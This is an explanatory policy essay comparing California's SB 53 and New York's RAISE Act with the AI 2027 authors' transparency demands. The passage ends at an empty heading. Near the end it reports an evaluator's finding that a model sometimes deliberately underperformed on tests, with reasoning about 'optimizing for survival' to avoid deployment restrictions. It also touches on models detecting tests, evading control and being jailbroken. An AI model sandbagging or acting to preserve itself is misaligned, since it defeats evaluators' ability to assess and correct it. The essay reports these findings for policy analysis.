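# California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act compared with the transparency demands of the AI 2027 authors

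## The two state laws and whom they cover

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) are state laws about the most advanced AI models, those trained with the most computing power. Both require the companies that build these models to disclose how they assess and handle catastrophic risk, and to report certain incidents to a state agency. Neither law sets a safety standard that models must meet or forbids the release of dangerous models. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

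*AI 2027* was written by people who want more disclosure than these laws require. Daniel Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published it in April 2025. The scenario follows an imagined AI company month by month as its models take over AI research, so that each generation speeds up the making of the next. If that happens within a few years, as its writers expect, the most capable models will do their most consequential work inside the company before any customer sees them, and people who judge AI by the products on sale will have outdated information.

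In its bill analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the forecast *AI 2027* in a footnote on how soon AI might match people at nearly all mental work.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at AI legislation. The first, SB 1047, reached the governor in 2024 and would have required much more than disclosure. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have written the detailed rules.

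Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest models might give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he objected that SB 1047 was not based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing.

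The governor therefore asked for evidence from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report takes no side on any bill and offers eight principles under the motto "trust but verify".

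The working group's argument for the motto was that AI companies understand their own models better than outsiders do, so sensible policy draws on their expertise, but an industry that alone holds the evidence about its product can withhold it. The group's examples were the tobacco companies' handling of research on smoking and the energy industry's internal documents on climate change, though it added that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies. It proposed requiring companies to publish what they know and giving outsiders ways to check it, such as independent model evaluations, legal protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

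Bommasani and colleagues also argued that lawmakers need not wait until AI has done visible harm. They pointed out that people can reliably predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. The evidence had also shifted since the veto. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and new research suggested that models can often detect when someone is testing them.

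Scott Singer, one of that report's two lead writers, later led another team that examined SB 53 a year after its passage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma, because regulating AI early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. The law lets companies design their own risk practices, requires them to disclose the evidence for those practices, and uses the disclosures to inform later policy. Ziosi and colleagues expect that later policy will have to deal with AI that fully automates AI research, the central development in *AI 2027*.

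That description fits the "trust" half of the law well, but legislators weakened the "verify" half before passage. After the bill first cleared the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they removed the independent audits planned from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and replaced public disclosure of companies' assessments of the risk from their own internal use of models with confidential summaries for the state. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener presented it as writing into law voluntary commitments that several developers had already made, which fairly describes its ambition. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

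### How New York came to copy California

New York's bill started out stricter. Both houses passed it on 12 June 2025, but it did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*), by which time California had its law. Hochul objected that the New York draft laid broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity". She reportedly threatened to replace the entire text with California's or else veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, negotiated a compromise that used California's text as its base but won back some measures that go further (Route Fifty, 2025, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*).

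Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes in the new year. This was about a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. New York routinely handles such agreements through a "chapter amendment", in which the governor signs the bill as passed and a second bill then alters it. The governor signed the second bill on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the whole of the earlier article and replaces it with a new one.

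Many online summaries of the RAISE Act still describe the old version of the law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* compares the old and current versions, which makes outdated summaries easy to spot. They mention "critical harm", a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries, or a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, none of which is in the current version.

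Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315.

### Which models and which companies

The two statutes share their main definitions almost word for word. (California's are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI legislation.) Both start with the *foundation model*, a general-purpose model that is trained on a broad range of data and can be adapted to many tasks. A foundation model is a **frontier model** if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Running continuously, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about eleven and a half days to reach that number.

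The count includes the original training run and everything the developer adds later, including fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards successful outputs), so a model can start below the threshold and cross it later. The wording may also cover a company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model, because the original run counts toward the total. Cooley advises such companies to check whether New York's law applies to them.

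A **frontier developer** is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun training one and intends to use the computing power that defines one. A company therefore cannot delay this status by withholding the model from release. A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are firms that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. An AI laboratory inside a big technology group therefore counts the whole group's revenue, but a laboratory does not count the revenue of a minority investor.

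Take an invented start-up that earned $80 million in 2026. It trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10^25 operations and plans to stop there, which leaves it outside both laws. In the spring of 2027 it changes its mind and adds a round of reinforcement learning that takes another 3 × 10^25. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, and the start-up is a frontier developer, though not a large one. When it releases the model it must publish a short transparency report that gives:

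- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and kinds of output the model supports
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use

It must also report the four kinds of critical safety incident listed in the statutes, and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk from its models. It does not have to publish a framework for managing that risk or summarize any risk assessment for the public or the state, even if its model is as capable as any from the largest developers. The civil penalties for disclosure failures do not apply to it either. If its revenue passes $500 million in 2028, the heavier duties begin in 2029.

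California's legislature chose the revenue threshold to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, and computing power is an imperfect one. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which kept the 10^26 figure. A very rich company whose models all stay under that figure has no obligations under either law. Bommasani and colleagues had already observed that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model. The amendment to New York's law also removed the original text's coverage of models derived from a frontier model by "distillation", in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another at much lower cost.

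In California, only the legislature can change the thresholds. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The New York office that administers the RAISE Act can write rules to implement it and ask for additional reports, but the statute doesn't expressly let the office change the thresholds.

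The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. SB 53 has no territorial clause, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

### What counts as a catastrophe, and as deployment

Most of what companies must disclose concerns **catastrophic risk**, and the legal term is narrower than the everyday phrase. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk may come from developing, storing or using the model as well as from deploying it, so a model that never leaves the building can pose one. But the harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the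 following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The details exclude many cases. Ten thousand small thefts by a model may not count as a "single incident". A cyberattack in which a criminal gang closely supervises the model seems to fall outside the second item, because a human is overseeing the conduct. Both laws also exclude information available elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and falls in share value. The exception for available information fits the working group's advice to look at marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to that already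 posed by earlier tools such as search engines.

A leap in capability poses a catastrophic risk in the legal sense only if it foreseeably raises the chance of one of the listed incidents. For a model that triples the speed of AI research, that would most plausibly be the third.

To **deploy** a model is to make it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. A company's own use doesn't count as deployment, and neither does giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model. A developer could therefore run a hundred thousand copies of an unreleased model as research staff for a year, and the transparency report would be due only when it deployed the model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. The law addresses these earlier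 risks mainly through the confidential summaries that large developers send to the state.

### The duties side by side

The two laws impose mostly the same kinds of duties, but only SB 53 specifically protects employees who report dangers, and only the RAISE Act requires a registration statement.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
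| Agency that receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | New office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) |
| Published framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Transparency report at deployment | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones |
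| Confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| No materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Specific protection for employees who report dangers | All frontier developers | None |
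| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | Large frontier developers |

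## What the AI 2027 authors want disclosed, and why

Daniel Kokotajlo was asking AI companies for disclosure before either law existed. In October 2024, about two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed four measures in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI on governance and on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Ball, who did not co-write *AI 2027*, was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center. They disagreed about SB 1047 but had found in private conversation that they agreed on much else.

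Ball and Kokotajlo complained that the most advanced research had moved inside a few companies, which rarely published it. The companies said that AI policy should come from democratic deliberation, but Ball and Kokotajlo replied that people cannot deliberate about systems they know nothing about. An uninformed public might pass harmful laws, or fail to pass laws it needed. A company might even build a world-changing system known only to its staff and a few senior officials, which both writers thought incompatible with republican government.

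### The four measures of 2024

Ball and Kokotajlo wanted companies to tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a model. A company would have to disclose only that the capability exists, not how the company achieved it. It could report through the federal AI Safety Institute, which would withhold the company's name.

Each company would define in its own safety plan which capabilities count as major. Suppose a plan lists the ability to do a junior AI researcher's job, and tests in March show that an unreleased model has it. The company would have to tell the public in March, even if it planned to release the model in September or not at all. But the measure depends on the quality of the plan, because a company whose plan lists no such capability would have nothing to report.

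In their article, Ball and Kokotajlo also asked companies to publish their **model specifications**, which set out the goals and principles a model is trained to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs. Ball and Kokotajlo thought publication would let users tell intended behavior from faults, and that outsiders would spot problems in a specification much as they do in open-source code. Their most important reason was democratic: people deserve to know what goals companies are training into systems that the economy and the government will come to rely on.

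A third document, the **safety case**, is a company's argument, with evidence, that a particular system will not cause a catastrophe. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish safety cases for models still inside the company, with redactions to protect trade secrets. No regulator would have to approve them. Scientists and the public would read and criticize them, but the company would not have to act on the criticism.

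The two writers recommended starting from the whistleblower protections in the final text of SB 1047, which covered employees who reported violations of the law or extreme risks. They thought that part of the bill was close to ideal.

All four measures are deliberately modest and could be adopted as laws or voluntary commitments. Ball and Kokotajlo chose transparency because they expected it to have fewer drawbacks than other regulation and to win wider support.

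### What Kokotajlo and his group added in 2025

Kokotajlo went further in April 2025, soon after *AI 2027* came out, with the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He wanted the heads of AI companies to say publicly that training AGI in secret would be wrong, and to promise not to do it. Reporting rules would then make secrecy impossible without breaking the promise. He endorsed the measures he had proposed with Ball and gave some further examples:

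- Once its models reach set scores on certain tests, a company posts a public leaderboard showing the best results of its internal models.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers get monitored access to every model the company is still using internally, so that they can look for faults and do alignment research.
- The company keeps its safety case up to date and invites public comment. Its employees may criticize the safety case on social media without showing their posts to the company first.

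Kokotajlo's proposal would give employees much more freedom to speak than whistleblower laws, which typically protect someone who reports a violation or a serious danger. An engineer could, for example, write that a paragraph of the safety case is unconvincing.

The group's next demand came out of a 2025 incident in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions with rants about white genocide in South Africa. The company blamed a rogue employee and published Grok's system prompt, the hidden text that precedes every conversation and tells a model how to behave. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* urged other companies to do the same and governments to consider requiring it. But a company with time to plan could train a bias into the model without putting it in the prompt, so the group wanted the model specification published too. It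 would accept redactions, such as a list of bomb-making techniques, if the company explained them and gave reasons to trust that they were honest.

A company could still publish one specification and train its model on another. The group answered that lying is riskier for companies than staying silent, and that an employee with good legal protection would expose the fraud. On this view, the disclosure rules depend on the whistleblower rules.

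The AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* describes a world that is ready for AI to take over AI research. Companies there disclose their internal capabilities and use staff surveys and experiments to estimate how much AI is speeding up their own research. Government agencies and nonprofits regularly interview the companies' leading researchers. Companies also publish safety cases, and if a case is too weak, they stop developing or deploying better models. That requirement goes much further than the TIME article, where a bad safety case had no consequence except criticism. The post presents this world as a goal but leaves detailed recommendations to a later project.

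The AI Futures Project mentioned SB 53 and the RAISE Act, then still bills, in a post mainly about the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. The group liked the code's rules on reporting serious incidents within days and on giving officials the model specification. It objected that the code did little about models a company uses only internally, gave employees no new whistleblower protection, and let companies keep most of their documents from the public. It noted that SB 53 went further than the code on whistleblowers and on publication. The group thought both state bills did many of the right things, but that only federal regulation could do the whole job, and that even good transparency law would be a first step.

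The same post asked companies to keep the government informed of their internal capabilities and of how well they protect their models from theft. Officials could then build up staff and expertise as capabilities rise. If they first hear of a superhuman AI researcher through a midnight phone call to the president, they probably can't do much to help.

*Early US policy priorities for AGI* is a guest post on the AI 2027 authors' blog by Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow at the research center Constellation. It is not the group's verdict on current legislation, though it is easily mistaken for one. It makes two main recommendations, both to the federal government. The first is that Congress set up a Joint Select Committee on AGI, perhaps for two years, with its own expert staff and the power to subpoena company leaders. The second is that the government adopt "sensible chip policy", meaning a registry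 of where AI chips are and who owns them, and a ready plan to refit data centers so that they can run approved models but not train new ones.

The post does not mention SB 53 or the RAISE Act. According to a note at the top, its views are not necessarily those of the AI Futures Project, although most of the project's employees tentatively agree with them. Only the committee has much to do with what companies disclose about their models, and it would mainly inform members of Congress, some of them in private.

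### Total research transparency

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*. Unlike *AI 2027*, which was a forecast, it is a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence (AI better than the best humans at everything) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The agreement includes what the group calls total research transparency, which means that nearly all frontier AI research, including algorithms, code and records of experiments, becomes public almost immediately.

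The plan keeps a few things secret. The most important are the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. The plan lets the weights leave the research data centers only for the separate data centers that serve customers, and it limits other outgoing information to about a megabyte per second. At that speed, a ten-terabyte file would take almost four months to send, even if nothing else were sent. Anyone may buy computing time in the research data centers and run experiments with the same access as company researchers. Customers' conversations with chatbots can also remain private, as Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

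The group compared this design with two more secretive ones that would also allow research to continue. For each it estimated what share of algorithmic progress would leak, possibly to secret projects that break the agreement:

| Design | What may leave the research data centers | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everything, open to the public, except some data and a little other sensitive information; weights bound for customer data centers | About 67% |
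| Filtered transparency | Reports approved by both governments, weights bound for customer data centers, and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only weights bound for customer data centers; researchers and auditors stay on site | About 14% |

These are very rough guesses, and the group says it has no security experts. If the guesses are roughly right, filtering saves less than one might hope, because researchers go home with the ideas in their heads. Keeping the researchers inside would save much more, but then outsiders could not check the safety cases. The group chose full openness because it fears bad regulation more than it fears secret projects.

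It also argues that full openness would weaken the motive to race. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable text, which people can monitor, but each company has a reason to study less readable methods in case a competitor develops them first. If all research were public, a company could see that nobody else had started, and competitors would soon share any advantage it gained. Partial disclosure would weaken the motive much less, because a company could still hope to keep its best ideas secret.

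This demand goes far beyond a published safety case. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, welcomed the idea in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence but said it would be very hard to achieve, because powerful companies would lose most of the value of their intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The researcher expected the world to settle for something weaker that relies on outside auditors. The plan's writers put the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%.

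*AI 2040* also includes an ordinary transparency law, a fictional "AI Transparency Act of 2027". Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that such reforms are good but leave the companies racing. He also regretted that nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first and would make a deal more likely. His near-term wish list, as 80,000 Hours reported it, includes whistleblower protection and more AI expertise in government, but also limits on the share of computing power that companies may spend on research. He would therefore still think the situation dangerous even if a state met every disclosure demand he has made.

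### The argument for openness

Kokotajlo gave his reasons most fully in *Training AGI in Secret*. He argues that AI that can automate AI research may exist for months before the public knows. During those months, a few people will judge whether it is safe, and they will have a stake in the answer. They may lose control of it, or use it to gain power over everyone else. He thinks both outcomes become less likely if more people know what is going on.

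**The AI may exist in secret.** Kokotajlo thought companies already had capabilities for some months before announcing them, and expected their leaders to lengthen the delay for fear of a public backlash, competitors and being shut down. Once AI does most of the research, fewer employees need to know about new capabilities. The AI Futures Project added a commercial motive. Chips that serve customers cannot do research at the same time, so a company whose models greatly speed up its own research has less reason to release them.

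Kokotajlo's one exception is training that needs millions of conversations with customers, which would be hard to hide. The argument doesn't require complete secrecy, which is unlikely in an industry where investors and engineers talk. Officials can dismiss a rumor as hype until a credible source confirms it.

**A few people with a stake in the answer would judge whether the newest models are safe.** Kokotajlo expected only a few dozen people to work on whether these models can be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials to decide which of their worries to act on. Acting on a worry might mean, for example, a redesign that makes a model's thoughts easier to monitor but takes months and produces a weaker model. People who had already approved the current design would have a strong motive to believe that it is fine. He compared this with the Manhattan Project,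 whose physicists had to work out whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, though they could at least use calculations to do so.

Kokotajlo gives a cynical reason why the White House would be involved. If a company kept the president in the dark, a whistleblower might get it shut down, but if the president already knew and approved, the whistleblower would look like a traitor. This is speculation about how particular people would behave, and events could go differently under another president or a stubborn Congress. The conflict of interest inside the company does not depend on this speculation.

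**They might lose control.** Some alignment failures are easy to find and fix, but in others the AI tries to stop people from noticing. Kokotajlo argued that a single hidden failure could be catastrophic once AI systems are more capable than people and have broad access to a company's computers. He expected hurried, largely automated research to produce at least a few such failures. By July 2026 he thought loss of control was more likely than not if the race continued. Many people would put the probability lower, but the case for disclosure holds even at a much lower probability, because the burden of publishing a safety case is small compared with the harm it might prevent.

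**The AI's makers might gain too much power.** If the AI does exactly what they want, a handful of people would command an AI workforce that could help them take over the government. They might also use it for smaller things, such as avoiding a trial for earlier recklessness.

A reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that publicity would not help much here, because whoever sets the AI's goals holds the power. If the developers went public, the reader argued, the government would probably take over, or a badly designed vote would produce a more or less random result. This is a good reason to doubt that openness is enough, but it doesn't show that secrecy would be better. Kokotajlo claimed only that a seizure of power becomes less likely when the rest of society can see it coming.

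**More people would find more mistakes.** Kokotajlo guessed that his measures would apply 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to safety cases and the models themselves. He gave no calculation for that range, and he conceded that the same small group would still make the decisions.

However, one evaluator's account of a single project fits what we would expect if Kokotajlo's argument is right. In Planned Obsolescence, the METR researcher described preparing a report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI. METR had to justify each question in advance, and company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a tiny group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. When the redactions were finished and more people joined the conversation, many new considerations came up.

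### Would disclosure help rivals and adversaries?

Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would intensify the race, and that whoever cut corners on safety or used AI most aggressively to seize power would win. The best protection seemed to be for good people to build AGI first. By April 2025, he thought instead that rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever anyone announced, and that the chaos of the moment would tempt even good people to abuse their power.

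That addresses how hard rivals try better than it addresses what they know. A company already working as hard as it can will still go faster if it learns which line of research works. How much it would learn depends on what disclosure is demanded. A competitor would learn very little from a bare notice that some model has reached a capability, and not much more from a model specification. It would learn a great deal if ten thousand researchers had access, because it could train its own model on the outputs. Kokotajlo wanted heavy monitoring, which would reduce this risk, but the objection is strongest against this kind of access.

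Even then, a smaller lead is bad for safety only if the leading company would have used its lead for safety. Someone who trusts the leader to slow down at the right moment has a reason to protect its secrets. Kokotajlo does not trust any company to do that. A rule that bound all of them would at least not put the company that disclosed most at a disadvantage.

On foreign adversaries, he argued that the Chinese government would find out anyway. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress, but the Soviet Union still learned about it. He admitted that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, but suspected company leaders and the White House of exaggerating the harm. Publishing safety cases would not help China race faster, and nobody was proposing to publish the model weights.

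This reply works only while security is poor, and Kokotajlo himself expects security to improve. Marsh notes that bad security is a little like transparency, so better security could make a secret leap in AI capabilities more likely. If companies learn to keep spies out, the Chinese government will get new information from published internal test scores. But the American public will also have lost an accidental source of information and will need the official ones more.

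In its plan for 2040, the group also warned that a company that must publish all its safety research may avoid research that could make it look bad. The near-term demands have the same weakness, since a company can avoid having to announce a dangerous capability by not testing for it. Outside researchers with access to the model could run the missing tests, which is a point in favor of the most contentious demand.

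### The near-term demands

Other organizations want some of the same things. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that Congress legislate on incident reporting, whistleblower protection, model specifications and transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated AI research. Leaving aside total research transparency and the proposals about chips, which need an international agreement or federal action, Kokotajlo and his group have asked for the following:

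1. **Notice of new capabilities.** The public hears promptly when a company first observes a major new capability, whether or not it has released the model. Once models reach set scores, the company also publishes the best results of its internal models.
2. **Reports on internal use and security.** Companies report how much AI is speeding up their own research. They keep the government informed of their internal capabilities and of how well they protect their models.
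3. **Published safety cases.** These cover internal models, stay up to date and are open to public comment, with redactions where necessary.
4. **Published model specifications and system prompts.** Companies explain any redactions.
5. **Access for outside researchers.** At least ten thousand of them can study the models a company is using internally, under monitoring.
6. **Protection and free speech for employees.** The law protects those who report violations or extreme risks, and employees may criticize the safety case in public without the company's approval.
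7. **Published safety frameworks and model reports.** The public can read the company's plans for managing severe risks and its evaluations of released models.
8. **Prompt incident reports.** Companies tell the authorities about serious incidents within days.

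## Published frameworks and model reports, and how they differ from safety cases

Both laws largely meet the demand for published safety frameworks and reports on released models. Neither requires the safety cases that Kokotajlo and his group also want companies to publish.

### What a framework must describe

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the framework must describe how the company approaches ten things:

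1. building national standards, international standards and agreed industry practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. reducing the risks that those assessments reveal
4. reviewing the assessments and precautions when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
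5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the precautions
6. updating the framework, and deciding when it has changed a model enough to owe a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

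The law lists these topics but sets almost no minimum standard for any of them. The company picks its own thresholds and precautions. The fifth item doesn't clearly require the company to use outsiders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, begins its section on external experts by stating that OpenAI "may" seek their input.

SB 53 sets the minimum scale of disaster that a framework must cover, starting at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's older and better-known safety document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's newer document uses figures close to those in SB 53, so it covers disasters that the older definition leaves out.

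New York's list has the same ten items, but the text printed by the New York State Senate requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A company that wrote only that it may consult experts would find that harder to defend in New York, because a regulator could reasonably ask which experts, when, and what happens if they object. The statute doesn't define how much detail is enough, but the office that administers the RAISE Act could do so by rule. The office may also require companies to send it their frameworks.

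### What a report on a model must contain

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the moment it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. From a smaller company this is little more than a product label. A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its framework
- the results of those assessments
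- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its framework for this model

New York copied these rules without changing their substance. Both laws let a company put the information in a system card, the longer technical document that AI companies often publish with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, gives test results for a coding model and describes work by several outside evaluators, including British and American government institutes.

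The law requires only "summaries," so companies have a lot of discretion over what to disclose. OpenAI describes the card's section on cybersecurity safeguards as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. The law does not require OpenAI to publish the full report. It also allows companies to release the summary and the model together, so outsiders have no guaranteed time to read the summary before the model comes out.

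### Changes, redactions and false statements

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and neither law prohibits a company from weakening its framework.

A company could drop one of its safety tests on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the revised framework on 31 March. It would meet the 30-day deadline, but the public might not learn of the missing test until three weeks after the release. The attorney general might argue that the company was still bound by the version on its website, but the statute does not settle the point.

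Publishing changes at least lets critics object to them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse a change in version 3.0 of its safety policy, which the index called a "walk-back" of commitments to pause, and to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. SB 53 would not require Anthropic to follow this advice.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules are close to what the AI Futures Project would accept for model specifications. But a company that only has to publish a summary can often leave out an awkward detail without redacting anything, so it doesn't have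 to explain the omission.

The rule against false statements covers more than the documents the law requires, so it could apply to a blog post or a comment to a journalist. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks.

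There is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes that an untested model is harmless, and announces this as fact, has acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably. A company that says nothing about a danger has a better defense, unless its silence makes another of its statements misleading.

### One danger in three documents

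The risk that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon shows how a framework, a model report and a safety case differ.

OpenAI's frameworks describe the model capabilities that would concern the company. In the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives meaningful help that enables someone with only a basic technical background to create a known biological or chemical threat. At this level, OpenAI requires stronger security for the model, and safeguards against misuse before release. The Frontier Governance Framework uses the same threshold for the second of its three tiers. These definitions don't show whether a given model has reached the threshold.

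The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex says that OpenAI treated the model as High in biology. Every model in the comparison beat the median expert's score of 22.1% on 350 virology questions, but all of them fell below the median expert's 42% on 108 questions about errors in published laboratory protocols. When deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI counts refusals as successes so that the model doesn't look less capable than it is. The card states that the company applied the same biological safeguards as for its earlier High models, but it does not argue that those safeguards are enough to stop a determined novice using this one.

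A safety case would have to make that argument. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 novices a year try to get this kind of help. The company has evidence that the model refuses 95% of them and that a separate monitor catches 90%. If the two safeguards fail independently, about 5 people get through. But if everyone who gets past the model also gets past the monitor, 50 do. A reader of the safety case could ask why the company believes the failures are independent, what 5 people could do with the help, and whether someone could steal the weights and remove both safeguards. A framework and a report could both be accurate even if nobody at the company had asked these questions.

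The card's cybersecurity section comes closer to a safety case. OpenAI describes how attackers might use the model, which safeguards hinder them and which risks remain, and then concludes that the risk is sufficiently small. One reason it gives is that attackers will find it hard to discover universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get around the safeguards on a wide range of requests. Yet OpenAI reports in the same card that the UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. Readers can therefore see that this reason supports the conclusion less than it seems to, though the finding doesn't refute the conclusion, because OpenAI also relies on detecting and banning people who use jailbreaks.

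### Why the laws stop at reports

The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 describes the bill as "very light-touch" and as relying on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. The major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, so the bill mostly made an existing practice mandatory for them.

A compulsory safety case looks more like a safety standard, because somebody has to decide how safe is safe enough, and both states had just backed away from banning the release of unreasonably risky models. This is probably why neither law includes safety cases, but it isn't a very good reason to leave out the version Ball and Kokotajlo proposed, which needs no regulator's approval and would fit a light-touch law.

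OpenAI would also have a starting point. Its Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding. Those are the main parts of a safety case. Having to publish the whole document might make its writers more guarded, which is a real drawback, but outsiders could at least check the reasoning.

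The reasoning matters most to the AI 2027 authors because they fear failures that a model hides. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. According to the system card, Apollo found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology. In some cases its written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on deployment. The overall rate of covert deception was low and similar to that of earlier models.

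Apollo also found that the model outperformed human experts at sabotaging AI research when told to do so in a simple simulated setting. Apollo warned that such gains in capability may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. A company can follow its framework and report every test score accurately without explaining why anyone should trust the scores. A safety case would have to include that explanation, because its conclusion depends on the scores being trustworthy.

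### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

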